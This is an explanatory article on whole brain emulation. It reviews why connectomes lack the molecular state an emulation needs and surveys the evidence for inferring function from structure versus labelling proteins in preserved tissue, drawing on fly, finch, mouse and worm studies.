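# Reading the molecular and chemical state of preserved brains for whole brain emulation

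## What an emulation needs to know beyond the wiring

A whole brain emulation would be a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce the brain's internal causal dynamics as well as its outward behaviour. Most proposals start from a preserved brain. A laboratory would fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, image each slice, and trace every neuron from one slice to the next. This would produce a connectome, a map of the synapses between neurons. Connectomes already exist for the roundworm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly.

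A connectome mostly describes the geometry of neurons and their connections. It does not include which receptors are at a synapse, which ion channels are in a cell's membrane, what chemical state those proteins were in, or which genes the cell was expressing. These details affect how a circuit behaves, so an emulation has to get them, or good substitutes, from another source.

Generic values are a risky substitute. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will most likely invent one, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of its author's brain. A brain model with the right wiring and made-up chemistry could fail similarly, behaving like a plausible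 member of the species rather than like the individual.

### How a neuron signals

A resting neuron is electrically negative inside. Potassium ions are plentiful inside the cell and sodium ions outside, and the resting membrane lets potassium through far more easily than sodium. Potassium leaks out and leaves negative charge behind, until the electrical pull inward roughly balances the tendency to diffuse outward. Byrne's university textbook chapter, *Resting Potentials and Action Potentials*, gives the resulting voltage as between −80 and −40 millivolts (mV), depending on the type of cell. If input raises the voltage past a threshold, the neuron fires an action potential, or spike, a pulse of about a millisecond that travels down the cell's output fibre, the axon, without fading. Stronger input makes spikes more frequent but not bigger.

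Ions cross the membrane through ion channels, protein pores that are often selective for one kind of ion. The number and type of open channels set the membrane's conductance, which is how easily current passes.

When a spike reaches the synapse at the end of an axon, it releases a chemical, the neurotransmitter, onto the next cell. Receptors on that cell bind the transmitter and open or close ion channels. *Neurotransmitter Receptors and Their Effects* (Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick, 2001) divides receptors into two classes. Receptors in the first class are themselves channels, and the response typically lasts a few milliseconds. Those in the second act on separate channels, and the effect is slower and can last much longer. Whether a transmitter excites or inhibits the cell depends on which channels it affects and on the ion concentrations on either side of the membrane, so identifying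 the transmitter is not enough to determine what a synapse does. Neuromodulators, chemical signals that change how neurons or synapses respond, often drift over a wide area, and a wiring diagram does not show where they go.

Proteins also change state after the cell has made them. The best-known change is phosphorylation, the attachment of a phosphate group. *Posttranslational modifications of AMPA receptors in synaptic function and memory*, a 2026 review, describes how phosphorylation affects the AMPA receptor, which responds to the transmitter glutamate. When the enzyme CaMKII phosphorylates the receptor at a site called S831, each open channel passes more current and the synapse gets stronger. Phosphorylation at another site, S845, makes the channel more likely to be open. Mice with mutations at both sites show significant deficits in long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of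 synapses after use. It is less certain how much of this phosphorylation occurs in an ordinary brain. *Synaptic memory and CaMKII*, a 2023 review, cites a report that the phosphorylated share of the receptor subunit containing these sites is "almost negligible" in living tissue, along with work that disputes it.

To express a gene, a cell copies it into messenger RNA (mRNA) and builds protein from the copy, so the mRNA in a neuron gives some indication of which channels and receptors the neuron is making.

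### Two cells with the same shape

A small calculation shows why the channels matter. The current carried by one kind of ion is its conductance times its driving force, as Stony Brook University's *Membrane Potential* sets out:

I = g × (V − E)

Here g is the conductance, V is the membrane voltage, and E is the reversal potential, the voltage at which that ion has no net tendency to move. At rest the currents sum to zero.

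Take two cells with identical shapes and identical connections. Cell A has a potassium conductance of 10 nanosiemens (nS) and a sodium conductance of 1 nS. Cell B has twice as much of each, 20 and 2 nS. The reversal potentials are −90 mV for potassium and +50 mV for sodium. Setting the sum of the currents to zero gives the resting voltage:

- Cell A: (10 × −90 + 1 × 50) / 11 = −77.3 mV
- Cell B: (20 × −90 + 2 × 50) / 22 = −77.3 mV

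Measuring only the resting voltage would not distinguish Cell A from Cell B. If a steady current of 110 picoamperes (pA) is injected, the voltage shifts by the current divided by the total conductance, which is 110/11 = 10 mV in Cell A and 110/22 = 5 mV in Cell B. The resting voltage depends on the ratio of the two conductances, and the response to input depends on their sum.

The difference can decide whether a cell fires. Suppose the threshold is −45 mV and, for simplicity, that the conductances stay fixed until the cell reaches it. Cell A then needs about 355 pA to fire and Cell B about 710 pA, so an input of 500 pA makes only Cell A spike. Cells of the same shape have the same membrane area, so they store about the same charge per millivolt. Cell B, with double the conductance, therefore settles to its new voltage in half the time.

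Zebra finches provide a real example. Daou and Margoliash (2020), in *Intrinsic neuronal properties represent song and error in zebra finch vocal learning*, recorded from one type of neuron in the birds' song system and gave each cell the same 100 pA pulse for a fifth of a second. Across 253 neurons from 51 adult birds, cells from the same bird tended to fire similar numbers of spikes with similar timing, while cells from different birds often differed sharply. The researchers fitted a model with five adjustable conductances to 151 of the cells. The estimated sodium conductance varied more than nineteenfold across the sample but only about 1.2-fold within an average bird. Birds with similar songs also had cells with similar intrinsic properties. When adult birds heard their own voices with a delay as they sang, the cells within each bird lost their uniformity within hours.

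These conductances are estimates from a model that treats each neuron as a single compartment, and Daou and Margoliash acknowledge that parameters they held constant could in principle explain some of the variation. Still, the study poses a problem for filling in channel data with an average for the cell type, since the average would remove a difference that tracks each bird's learned song.

Other variation seems to cancel out. *Correlations in Ion Channel mRNA in Rhythmically Active Neurons* examines the crab's stomatogastric ganglion, a small rhythm-generating circuit. Within one cell type, mRNA levels for ion channels vary up to fivefold between cells and track the measured conductances. The cells can still produce very similar activity, possibly because the levels of certain channels rise and fall together. But an emulation that used an accurate measurement for one of two correlated channels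 and a guess for the other could match the cell's behaviour less closely than one that used averages for both.

### The 2008 roadmap

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out what an emulation would require, drawing on a workshop that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held in May 2007. For a model that divides each neuron into small electrical compartments, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that a scan must capture much more than wiring, including the ion channels, receptors and neurotransmitters present, any electrical synapses, the electrical properties of the membrane, the phosphorylation states of synapses, and the state of gene expression. They thought geometry might supply some of this information, such as whether a synapse excites or inhibits, but said it was unclear how much geometry could reveal about synaptic strength or the type of neuromodulator.

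How much of the list an emulation needs depends on how fine-grained the model must be. The roadmap uses a scale of eleven levels, adapted from one that John Fiala introduced at the workshop, running from abstract computational modules (level 1) to quantum interactions (level 11). Each level from 4 to 9 keeps what the level before it contains and adds something:

| Level | Name | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
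| 4 | Spiking neural network | Firing properties and changing synaptic states, on top of connectivity |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channel types, properties and states; ion concentrations, currents, voltages; modulation states |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters in each compartment |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and levels of gene expression |
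| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins assemble into larger units |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those units sit, and the cell's internal geometry |

The data list for compartment models includes gene expression, but the scale places compartment models at level 5 and gene expression at level 7. One way to reconcile the list with the scale is to separate what a project must measure from what it must simulate. For example, a project might measure mRNA to learn about a neuron's channels, then simulate the channels without the mRNA.

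Sandberg and Bostrom also polled the workshop participants informally, and the consensus was that emulation would need level 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others suggested that elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first, but that most mature emulation would use levels 4 and 5 once researchers understood the basics. Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum for capturing an individual brain, but that level 6 or finer was probably needed to capture the effects of ion channels, protein changes and random synaptic transmission. The poll is weak evidence about brains because it reflects the judgement of a small, interested group, with thirteen participants named in the acknowledgements.

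In a 2010 guest post, *Doug Clow on the Whole Brain Emulation roadmap*, Doug Clow put the minimum at level 8, based on what he called gut instinct. He argued that proteins do the work of the cell, and that many of them switch between a few shapes that determine what they do. He doubted that chemically scanning a whole brain was possible at all, partly because dye molecules are large and would probably destroy information as they moved through the tissue. But he guessed that a model could often represent a protein's shape with little more than one bit.

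A reader commented under Clow's post that protein states obviously matter, and that the real question is whether a model can treat all neurons of a class as one type and still predict how individual brains differ. This is close to asking whether the brain has what the roadmap calls scale separation, which means that below some level the details stop affecting the larger dynamics and a summary can replace them. Sandberg and Bostrom treated scale separation as an assumption that needed testing, and accepted that whole brain emulation would be infeasible without it. The finch data suggest that the class is too coarse a summary for at least one kind of neuron.

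The roadmap also rates possible complications by how likely an emulation is to need them. It gives a rating of "very likely" to both neuromodulators and ion channels that biologists had not yet discovered. At the time, biologists knew of about ten major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators. Sandberg and Bostrom cited an estimate that researchers would discover about 50 more transmitters as they matched the remaining "orphan" receptors to their signals. They also counted at least 143 genes in the voltage-gated family of ion channels alone, and estimated that cells could produce at least ten times as many variants by combining and modifying the parts.

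They rated the implementation problems for both as "minor", reasoning that new modulators and channels would resemble known ones. That is reasonable for the software, where another channel type means a few more equations, but too optimistic for the whole project, because someone also has to find each new molecule in the tissue and measure what it does. They themselves call quantitative models of neuromodulation "a sizeable challenge".

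The brain's momentary dynamical state is at the other end of the ratings. It consists of the spikes in progress, the calcium levels and the modulators still diffusing when the brain stopped, and they judged it "very unlikely" that an emulation needs it. Such a need would rule out most of the scanning methods they considered. Their evidence is that people wake from comas, and that some survive near-drowning in cold water after their brain activity has temporarily ceased. Losing this state would probably cause amnesia for the period just before the scan. The argument holds up well for electrical activity, but it doesn't show that an emulation can do without receptors, channels or lasting protein states, because the people who recovered still had theirs.

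### From image to parameter

Sandberg and Bostrom expected image processing to be manageable, but they worried about the next step, turning an image into the numbers a model needs. They called this the "hardest and currently least understood issue" in interpreting a scan.

The roadmap's chapter on scanning is more confident than this verdict allows. It concludes that if emulation needs only level 5 or a coarser level, microscopes already appear to have the necessary resolution, and the remaining work is handling the tissue and scaling up. But level 5 includes ion channel types, which resolution alone does not reveal. Electron microscopy of brain tissue normally relies on heavy metals that stain cell membranes, and an image with pixels 5 nanometres wide can trace the thinnest axon without identifying the channels in it. Cells A and B could look the same at that resolution. The chapter calls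 for methods that map proteins only if emulation must go finer than level 5. Channels are proteins, so level 5 already requires such methods, unless some other visible feature of the cell shows which channels it has.

In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed scanning a neural system whose function is already known and testing how much of that function different methods of interpretation can deduce from the images. Choosing the system was a problem in 2008. *C. elegans* had a complete wiring diagram but no detailed electrophysiology, probably because its neurons are so small. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested snails, fruit flies and the retina as alternatives, and made deducing all relevant functional properties from scan data a milestone on the way to emulation.

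Nobody had reached that milestone by 2025. Methods for mapping wiring had improved greatly. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of reconstructing a neuron at roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work, down from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm connectome, and the largest dense reconstruction in a mouse covered about 120,000 neurons. Methods for recording neural activity had improved more slowly. The largest recordings in mice reached about a million neurons, around 1 per cent of the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect single-cell coverage of large brains to stay limited for the foreseeable future. Projects on mammals will therefore have to infer most neurons' properties from preserved tissue. Yet electron microscopy still captured very little about receptor types or the distribution of ion channels, researchers had not established which biological details a faithful emulation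 requires, and inferring function directly from structure "remains an unsolved challenge".

There are three ways to get this information. The first is to keep trying to infer the function of cells and synapses from their visible anatomy. This assumes that the anatomy carries enough information, even though "silent" synapses, which lack working AMPA receptors, looked like any others in the micrographs that the roadmap cites. The second is to label the molecules in the tissue and image them along with the wiring. Array tomography, which stains and restains ultrathin sections, had begun to do this by 2007. The third is to record living neurons, measure which genes and proteins the same cells express, and use the link between the two to predict how neurons in a preserved brain would behave. The roadmap anticipated this approach when it suggested that mRNA levels might reveal a neuron's functional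 type.

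## The case for inferring function from structure

Electron microscopy may show enough of a neuron to infer which channels and receptors it has, even though it does not show them directly. The argument is that a neuron's shape and connections identify its type, and cells of one type express largely the same genes, so they should have much the same channels, receptors and transmitters. A laboratory could measure those in other animals and put the results in a reference table. The scan would then only have to capture what differs between brains. On this view, that is mostly which neurons connect and how strongly, and the size of a synapse indicates its strength.

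Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who develops electron microscopes for brain mapping, is a prominent advocate of brain preservation and took part in the 2007 workshop. Hayworth (2015) called mind uploading a "technically achievable, potentially desirable, long-term goal" and judged that a recent brain preservation method seemed sufficient to support it. In a prize document, the Brain Preservation Foundation (2019), whose preservation prize Hayworth has promoted, argued that when a synapse strengthens, its structure changes in lasting ways that an electron microscope can detect in chemically preserved tissue. Preservation should therefore retain the pattern of connections and details such as the sizes of dendritic spines, the small protrusions that receive most excitatory synapses in the cortex. The foundation conceded that the evidence was "nowhere near sufficient" to prove this and that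 possible exceptions already existed.

Adrienne Fairhall, a computational neuroscientist at the University of Washington, argues in BrainFacts' *Uploading the Brain* that neurons also store memories by resetting their own excitability and changing their ion channels, which a connectome would miss. The zebra finches' neurons changed their firing within hours of delayed feedback, which suggests that excitability can at least track experience.

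### Types and transmitters

The first step of the argument, inferring a neuron's type from its shape, works well in the fruit fly. In *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) mapped 166,691 neurons in the brain and nerve cord of a male fly and sorted them into 11,691 types by shape and connectivity. They matched 97.5 per cent of the neurons to a type in an earlier connectome from another animal.

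Inferring a cell's chemistry from its type is harder to check, and neurotransmitters are the best-studied case. In the mammalian cortex, experts can usually tell an excitatory synapse from an inhibitory one by eye. *Study of the Size and Shape of Synapses* explains that excitatory synapses generally have a thicker density on the receiving side than inhibitory ones. Human annotators have no such reliable cue in flies, and biologists knew the transmitter for only about 700 of some 7,000 cell types in the fly's central brain.

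Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, trained a neural network to fill the gap. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Collect cell types whose transmitter is already known from gene expression or antibody staining. The team found 356 in 21 studies.
2. Find the same cells in an electron microscopy dataset by their shape. In the main dataset this gave 3,025 neurons with 211,564 output synapses.
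3. Label every output synapse with its neuron's transmitter, assuming that a neuron releases only one of the six under study (acetylcholine, glutamate, GABA, serotonin, dopamine and octopamine).
4. Cut out a cube of image, 640 nanometres on a side, around each synapse. The cube takes in the vesicles that hold the transmitter, the cleft between the two cells, and the T-bar, a dense structure at the release site.
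5. Show the network batches of cubes, compare its guesses with the labels, and adjust its internal weights to reduce the error.
6. Test it on neurons that contributed nothing to the training.

On 40,104 synapses from 185 test neurons, the network averaged 87 per cent accuracy per synapse. When the team assigned each neuron the most common prediction among its synapses, accuracy per neuron rose to 94 per cent. On a second dataset, in which software had located the synapses and made some false detections, accuracy was 78 per cent per synapse and 91 per cent per neuron.

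Voting across a neuron's synapses improves accuracy less than it would if errors fell at random. Only neurons with more than 30 synapses were included. With random errors, a vote among 31 synapses that are each 87 per cent reliable would fail for fewer than one neuron in a million, but the vote actually failed for about 6 in 100. The errors must therefore cluster in particular cells, and collecting more images of those cells would not fix them. Eckstein and colleagues also found that when the network's predictions were uncertain for one neuron, they tended to be uncertain for the matching neuron on the other side of the brain or in another brain. This suggests a biological cause, such as a transmitter outside the training data.

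The network did worst on serotonin, identifying 33 per cent of known serotonin cell types in one dataset and 38 per cent in the other. It also assigned dopamine to the Kenyon cells, a large class of neurons in the fly's memory centre that actually use acetylcholine.

To find out which features the classifier was using, the team trained another network to redraw a synapse as if it had a different transmitter, then looked for the smallest change that flipped the classifier's prediction. Annotators who did not know the predicted transmitter then checked the candidate features on 222 real synapses. Acetylcholine synapses had brighter clefts than GABA or glutamate synapses, and glutamate synapses had larger vesicles than GABA synapses. This is probably the best evidence for the structural view, because the images contained chemical information that experts had been unable to read. The same procedure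 might reveal a visible trace of a particular ion channel, if such a trace exists and someone can supply thousands of labelled examples.

The assumption of one transmitter per neuron is only approximately true. *Single-Cell Transcriptomic Reveals Dual and Multi-Transmitter Use in Neurons Across Metazoans* reports that, of 7,102 neurons from fly larvae, 612 expressed marker genes for both GABA and glutamate, and 361 for both GABA and acetylcholine. Expressing the genes does not prove that a cell releases both transmitters, but a classifier that assigns only one transmitter to each neuron could not identify the cells that do.

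Identifying a neuron's transmitter also doesn't identify the receptors it acts on. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* notes that no robust methods exist for detecting neuromodulation by peptides, small protein-like signals of which the fly has about 53. The male connectome comes with transmitter predictions, but it still lacks this receptor and peptide information.

### What models can do with wiring and signs

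Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a model of the whole fly brain from little more than synapse counts and the predicted transmitters. Each neuron has a voltage v and a synaptic input s, which follow two equations:

dv/dt = (s − (v − V_rest)) / T

ds/dt = −s / τ

When an upstream neuron spikes, s rises by 0.275 mV for each synapse between the two cells if the transmitter is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. The input then fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds, while the voltage drifts back to rest with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. The neuron rests at −52 mV and fires at −45 mV. With these values, one spike raises the voltage by at most about 0.043 mV per synapse, so a resting neuron fires only if spikes arrive through roughly 160 excitatory synapses at once.

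All 127,400 neurons share these numbers. The 0.275 mV is the only free parameter, and the rest came from earlier fly studies. Cells A and B from the previous section, which had the same shape but different conductances, would be identical in this model.

The model still does well on feeding. When sugar touches a hungry fly's mouthparts, the fly extends its proboscis, a movement that depends partly on a motor neuron called MN9. Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons set off MN9 in every run. After the researchers shuffled the connection weights, the same activation set off MN9 in 1 run out of 100. They also used light to activate 106 cell types in real flies. The model predicted that 11 types would move the proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did.

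The model's predictions were 95 per cent accurate in the proboscis screen, but predicting "no" every time would have been 87 per cent accurate, because so few cell types move the proboscis. Across all 164 predictions that the team could test, 91 per cent agreed with experiment. The more informative figure is 84 per cent, which excludes this screen.

Some of the errors seem to come from missing chemistry. A cell type called Usnea had no important role in the model, although flies need it to respond normally to sugar. When the team disrupted a gene for processing neuropeptides in Usnea, the flies behaved much as they did when Usnea was silenced, so the cell may signal with peptides that the model leaves out. The model also handles inhibition poorly, because its neurons do not fire without input, so an inhibitory cell often has no activity to suppress. Shiu and colleagues consider the model's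 absolute firing rates unlikely to be accurate.

Another approach is to fit the unknown values. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the fly's motion-detecting pathways. They assumed that cells of one type share a resting voltage and a time constant, and that each pairing of types has a single strength per synapse, which left 734 free parameters. They then trained the model to detect motion in video clips, without using recordings of neural activity.

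The trained models agreed with measurements from 26 studies. Some fly neurons respond more to light switching on and others to light switching off. The median prediction of the ten best models was right for all 32 cell types whose preference biologists knew. The models also picked out T4 and T5, the fly's known motion detectors.

Two details limit how far this result supports the structural view. First, Lappalainen and colleagues took the sign of each connection from measurements of transmitter and receptor expression, so the model already included molecular data. Without measured signs, the on/off predictions were no longer accurate. Second, training did not always produce the correct tuning. Across 50 trained models, the neuron T4c, which responds to upward motion in real flies, was tuned to upward motion in some, downward motion in others, and neither in the rest. The models with downward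 tuning performed the task almost as well as those with upward tuning, with an average error of 5.316 compared with 5.297, a difference of less than half a per cent.

Fitting a model to a task recovers what a circuit needs to do something every healthy fly can do. This gives little reason to expect it to recover how one fly differs from another, which matters for emulation. For most circuits in a human brain, nobody could even specify the task.

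### Descriptions of what cells do

*Neural circuit function inference with LLMs* (Yin and Cardona, 2026) used a language model to infer what each cell type in the fly brain is for. The software first searched the literature and extracted known functions for 411 of about 9,000 types. For each type, it then gave the model the excitatory and inhibitory paths to and from that type, along with the known functions of its partners, but withheld anything already known about the type itself. It then asked the model for the type's likely role.

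One prediction has had an independent check. The language model described a cell type called LoVPN as a detector of salient visual objects that other senses can suppress. A paper published in June 2026, after the model's release, reported that LoVPN responds more strongly to light once a fly has lost its antennae. For 488 types with known functions, the model's description was on average closer in wording to the published description of the same type than to those of other types. Yin and Cardona say they have not checked whether similar wording means the same function or just a similar context.

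Even an accurate description does not supply a model's parameters. "Detects salient objects unless other senses intervene" does not specify a threshold, a time constant or the size of a response in millivolts, and many combinations of those values would fit it. Cells A and B would get the same description because they have the same connections. Such descriptions could still suggest tasks on which to train models like Lappalainen's. But they rely on transmitter predictions from images to determine the signs of connections, so a wrong prediction could lead to a confident description of the wrong role.

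### Synapse size as a guide to strength

Knowing synaptic strengths would make the fitting problem much easier. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They gave a new network the wiring of an original, trained it on the same task, and compared the activity of matching neurons. The median correlation was 0.85 when neurons connected to 10 per cent of their possible partners, but only 0.38 when they connected to 80 per cent. Adding even a noisy estimate of each connection's strength raised the median correlation above 0.9 at every connection density.

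In *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse* (2021), Simone Holler and colleagues recorded from connected pairs of neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then found the synapses between them with an electron microscope. The size of the response increased roughly linearly with the size of the synapse. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* summarises wider evidence that the volume of a spine correlates well with the strength of its synapse and with the sizes of the synapse's other parts.

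The same experiment also showed why synapse size is an incomplete guide to strength. According to the University of Zurich, each synapse has several sites that can release packets of transmitter at the same time, so it can regulate its strength more dynamically than neuroscientists had thought. Size may set the maximum a synapse can deliver, with the probability of release determining how much it delivers for a given spike. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers* cites recordings from rat cortex in which the responses between pairs of cells varied twentyfold and depended only weakly on the number of synapses. In simulations, differences in release probability accounted for most of the variation. However, the staining hid the details of each synapse, so size could explain part of the variation.

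Errors in inferring synaptic strength from structure matter more when they are correlated across synapses. A cortical neuron adds up many inputs, so independent random errors in their estimated strengths partly cancel, but errors that push many synapses in the same direction do not. A neuromodulator that lowers release probability across a region would cause correlated errors, and so would a change in phosphorylation that raised the current through every AMPA receptor without making the synapses bigger.

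An emulation could not rely on only the largest synapses either. *How synaptic strength, short-term plasticity, and input synchrony contribute* describes work in ferret visual cortex in which a neuron's preferences depended on the combined weight of all its active synapses, and the strongest few were not enough to predict them.

### Silent synapses and signals outside synapses

Silent synapses can differ in shape from working ones, as Vardalaki, Chung and Harnett showed in *Filopodia are a structural substrate for silent synapses in adult neocortex* (2022). They had looked like a clear counterexample to the structural view, because they resembled working synapses in the micrographs that Sandberg and Bostrom cited. The 2022 study imaged proteins at 2,234 synapses on one class of neuron in the visual cortex of adult mice. About a quarter lacked AMPA receptors, and these sat at the tips of filopodia,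 protrusions thinner than ordinary spines. Electrical recordings confirmed that filopodia lacked the normal AMPA response.

Filopodia are visible under an electron microscope, so this result favours Hayworth's side. A model could treat a synapse on a filopodium as silent by default. But the researchers needed protein labels to discover this rule, and they established it for one cell class in one region. Someone would have to repeat the work in other cell classes and regions, and check whether any synapses on ordinary spines are silent too.

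Function is harder to infer from structure in *C. elegans*. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues tested how well the worm's wiring predicts signalling. They activated neurons one at a time with light and recorded the responses of others across the worm's head, covering 23,433 pairs. The measured signals differed from predictions based on anatomy. Mutant worms with impaired neuropeptide release lost some of the signals, which showed that part of the difference came from neuropeptides travelling outside synapses. Some of these signals arrived in less than a second, between neurons with no direct connection. The atlas also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the anatomical models did.

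This is strong evidence that wiring alone is not enough to infer function, but weaker evidence against wiring plus reference tables, because many of the unexplained signals ran between cells that express a matching peptide and receptor. If cell type determines that expression, a table could list the likely senders and receivers, and the model could add the missing links. The table would still have to supply the amounts of peptide and receptor, which may change with hunger, stress or experience.

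### From flies to mammals

The fly is unusually well suited to reference tables because its cell types contain so few neurons. In the partial female connectome that Eckstein and colleagues used, a typical cell type has two neurons on each side of the brain, and 41 per cent of types have only one, so a table of types is almost a table of individual cells. In the mammalian cortex, a single type can include a vast number of neurons, and one entry has to describe them all.

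Mammals are easier in other respects. Experts can already tell excitatory from inhibitory synapses in the cortex by eye, and the best evidence linking synapse size to strength comes from mice.

Neither fly model has been tested on what matters most for emulation, which is whether a scan can predict how a particular fly differs from the average. Shiu and colleagues took the wiring from one fly and compared their model with experiments on others. Lappalainen and colleagues pieced their wiring together from separate reconstructions and assumed that it repeats across the eye. Good agreement under these conditions means that flies are much alike in how they taste sugar and see motion.

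Whether function can be inferred from structure depends on how much function varies among cells and synapses that look the same, both within one brain and between brains. The amount of variation seems to differ from one property to another. Transmitters in the fly vary little, since image-based predictions for 2,626 cell types agreed between two animals 95 per cent of the time. The estimated sodium conductance of the finches' song neurons varies a lot, mostly between birds, and no one has shown that a bird's value can be inferred from electron micrographs.

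## The case for labelling proteins in the tissue

The most direct way to learn how many sodium channels a neuron has is to stain the tissue for them. Laboratories use antibodies, immune proteins that each bind to a particular site, or epitope, on another molecule. They attach a fluorescent dye to antibodies against a chosen receptor or ion channel, soak the tissue in the labelled antibodies, and photograph where the dye collects. If a synapse's behaviour depends on its molecules, and those molecules vary between brains, an emulation project should measure them in the brain it is copying rather than use values from other animals.

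Light microscopes make this difficult because they blur together objects less than 200 to 300 nanometres apart, about the width of a small dendritic spine's head, and can distinguish only a few colours of dye at a time.

### Array tomography

Array tomography reduces the blur by cutting the tissue into very thin sections, and gets round the colour limit by restaining them. Micheva, Simhal and colleagues (2024), in *Data-driven synapse classification reveals a logic of glutamate receptor composition*, applied it to the cortex of an adult mouse:

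1. Cut the fixed tissue into a series of sections 70 nanometres thick.
2. Apply antibodies against a few molecules and photograph the fluorescence.
3. Wash the antibodies off and apply new ones. Four cycles covered 11 molecules, including four subunits of the AMPA receptor and two of the NMDA receptor, another receptor for glutamate.
4. Stain the same sections with heavy metals and image them with an electron microscope.
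5. Align the two sets of images, so that each synapse has both a shape and a set of molecular readings.

Across 410 excitatory synapses, the area of contact between the two cells accounted for 83 per cent of the variation in total PSD-95, a scaffold protein on the receiving side. This is partly because fluorescence is summed over a larger area in a larger synapse.

The relationship between synapse size and receptors was less simple. Larger synapses had higher concentrations of AMPA receptor subunits but lower concentrations of NMDA receptor subunits. Among 72 spines with large heads, those with thick necks had more of the NMDA subunit GluN2B and the AMPA subunit GluA1, although their heads were about the same size. Head size alone would not reveal this difference, but an electron microscope also shows the neck.

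The parent neuron was a surprisingly weak predictor of a synapse's receptor content. Synapses on the same dendrite were only modestly more alike than synapses in general, and spine shape was a far better predictor. This counts against using a reference table that gives one receptor value per cell type, but it is fairly encouraging for reading receptors from structure. Cell class still mattered in one respect, since synapses onto inhibitory neurons had more GluA1 and GluA4.

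Other studies disagree about NMDA receptors. *Layer-specific distribution and expression pattern of AMPA- and NMDA-type glutamate receptors* used gold particles to count receptors in rat cortex. Counts of both receptors rose with the area of the postsynaptic density, the protein-rich patch beneath the receiving membrane, and that area accounted for 73 to 86 per cent of the variation. *ORANGE*, a 2020 paper on tagging proteins by gene editing, found almost no relation between NMDA receptor signal and PSD-95 signal across 450 clusters. The *ORANGE* result is compatible with Micheva's, because a fixed number of receptors becomes less concentrated as a synapse grows. The rat counts are hard to reconcile with either result. For now, a rule for inferring NMDA receptors from synapse size would depend on which paper it was based on.

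### Expansion microscopy

Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue so that an ordinary microscope can resolve it. Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025), in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, developed a version called LICONN that can trace every neuron in a block:

1. Pump fixative through the blood vessels of an anaesthetised mouse. The fixative contains acrylamide, a building block of the gel, which bonds to molecules in the cells.
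2. Slice the brain and treat the slices with chemicals that attach more anchor points to the proteins.
3. Soak the slices in gel ingredients and let the gel set, which ties the proteins into it.
4. Heat the gel to 95 °C in detergent for 100 minutes, so that the tissue loosens and can stretch.
5. Put the gel in water, where it swells about fourfold in each direction and carries the proteins apart.
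6. Apply antibodies, which can now reach proteins that crowding had hidden.
7. Add a gel that does not swell, to hold the new size, and then another that does. The tissue ends up about 16 times its original length.
8. Stain all proteins with a general dye, which brings out the outline of every cell, and image the gel.

The microscope resolved about 280 nanometres sideways and 730 in depth. Dividing by 16 gives roughly 20 and 50 nanometres in the original tissue.

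The team imaged about a million cubic micrometres of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours. In a smaller block of hippocampus, software correctly reconstructed 92.8 per cent of the links along neurons that people had traced by hand. People who traced 37 axons using only the general stain took one wrong path in 880 micrometres.

The labelled proteins included an NMDA receptor subunit, a calcium channel on the sending side of synapses, a potassium channel that marks certain inhibitory neurons, and connexin-43, which forms electrical junctions between support cells called astrocytes. But Tavakoli and colleagues generally labelled only one or two proteins per sample, and they used no antibodies on the million-cubic-micrometre block.

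For that block they instead trained a neural network to predict the locations of two proteins from the general stain. The training tissue had been labelled for bassoon and SHANK2, scaffold proteins on opposite sides of an excitatory synapse. In a test volume the network scored 0.92 for detecting whole synapses, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false detections. A project could reduce staining in the same way, by labelling a protein in a small sample and predicting it everywhere else. But bassoon and SHANK2 belong to structures that are already conspicuous in the image, whereas an ion channel scattered thinly along a dendrite may leave no trace for a network to learn.

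### Barcodes and functional labels

Tracing neurons is still expensive. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, note that a recent map of about 1,500 mouse neurons needed more than a million manual corrections. Their method, PRISM, addresses this by giving neurons distinguishable labels before the animal dies. Park, Sheridan and colleagues describe the PRISM experiment in full in *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context*.

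The team injected a mixture of viruses into a mouse's hippocampus. Each virus carried the gene for one of 18 marker proteins that fill the cell. Infection is random, so neurons make different combinations of the markers, out of 2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143 possibilities. About 80 per cent of the cells had a unique combination. Software can use these combinations as barcodes to separate neurons that touch and to rejoin a neuron across a gap in the tissue. The expected distance before a tracing error was eight times as long with barcodes as with a single fluorescent marker.

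PRISM read 23 proteins, but 18 of them were barcodes, which are foreign to the brain and only identify cells. They carry no information about how a neuron fires. The other five were synaptic proteins: synapsin, bassoon, PSD-95, a transporter that loads GABA into vesicles, and a subunit of a GABA receptor, the only receptor protein among the 23. The barcodes also require an injection into a living brain, so they can't be used on brains already in storage.

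| | LICONN | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion | About 16-fold | 5-fold |
| Largest volume reported | About 1 million cubic micrometres | About 10 million cubic micrometres |
| Resolution | About 20 nm sideways, 50 nm in depth | Voxels of 35 × 35 × 80 nm |
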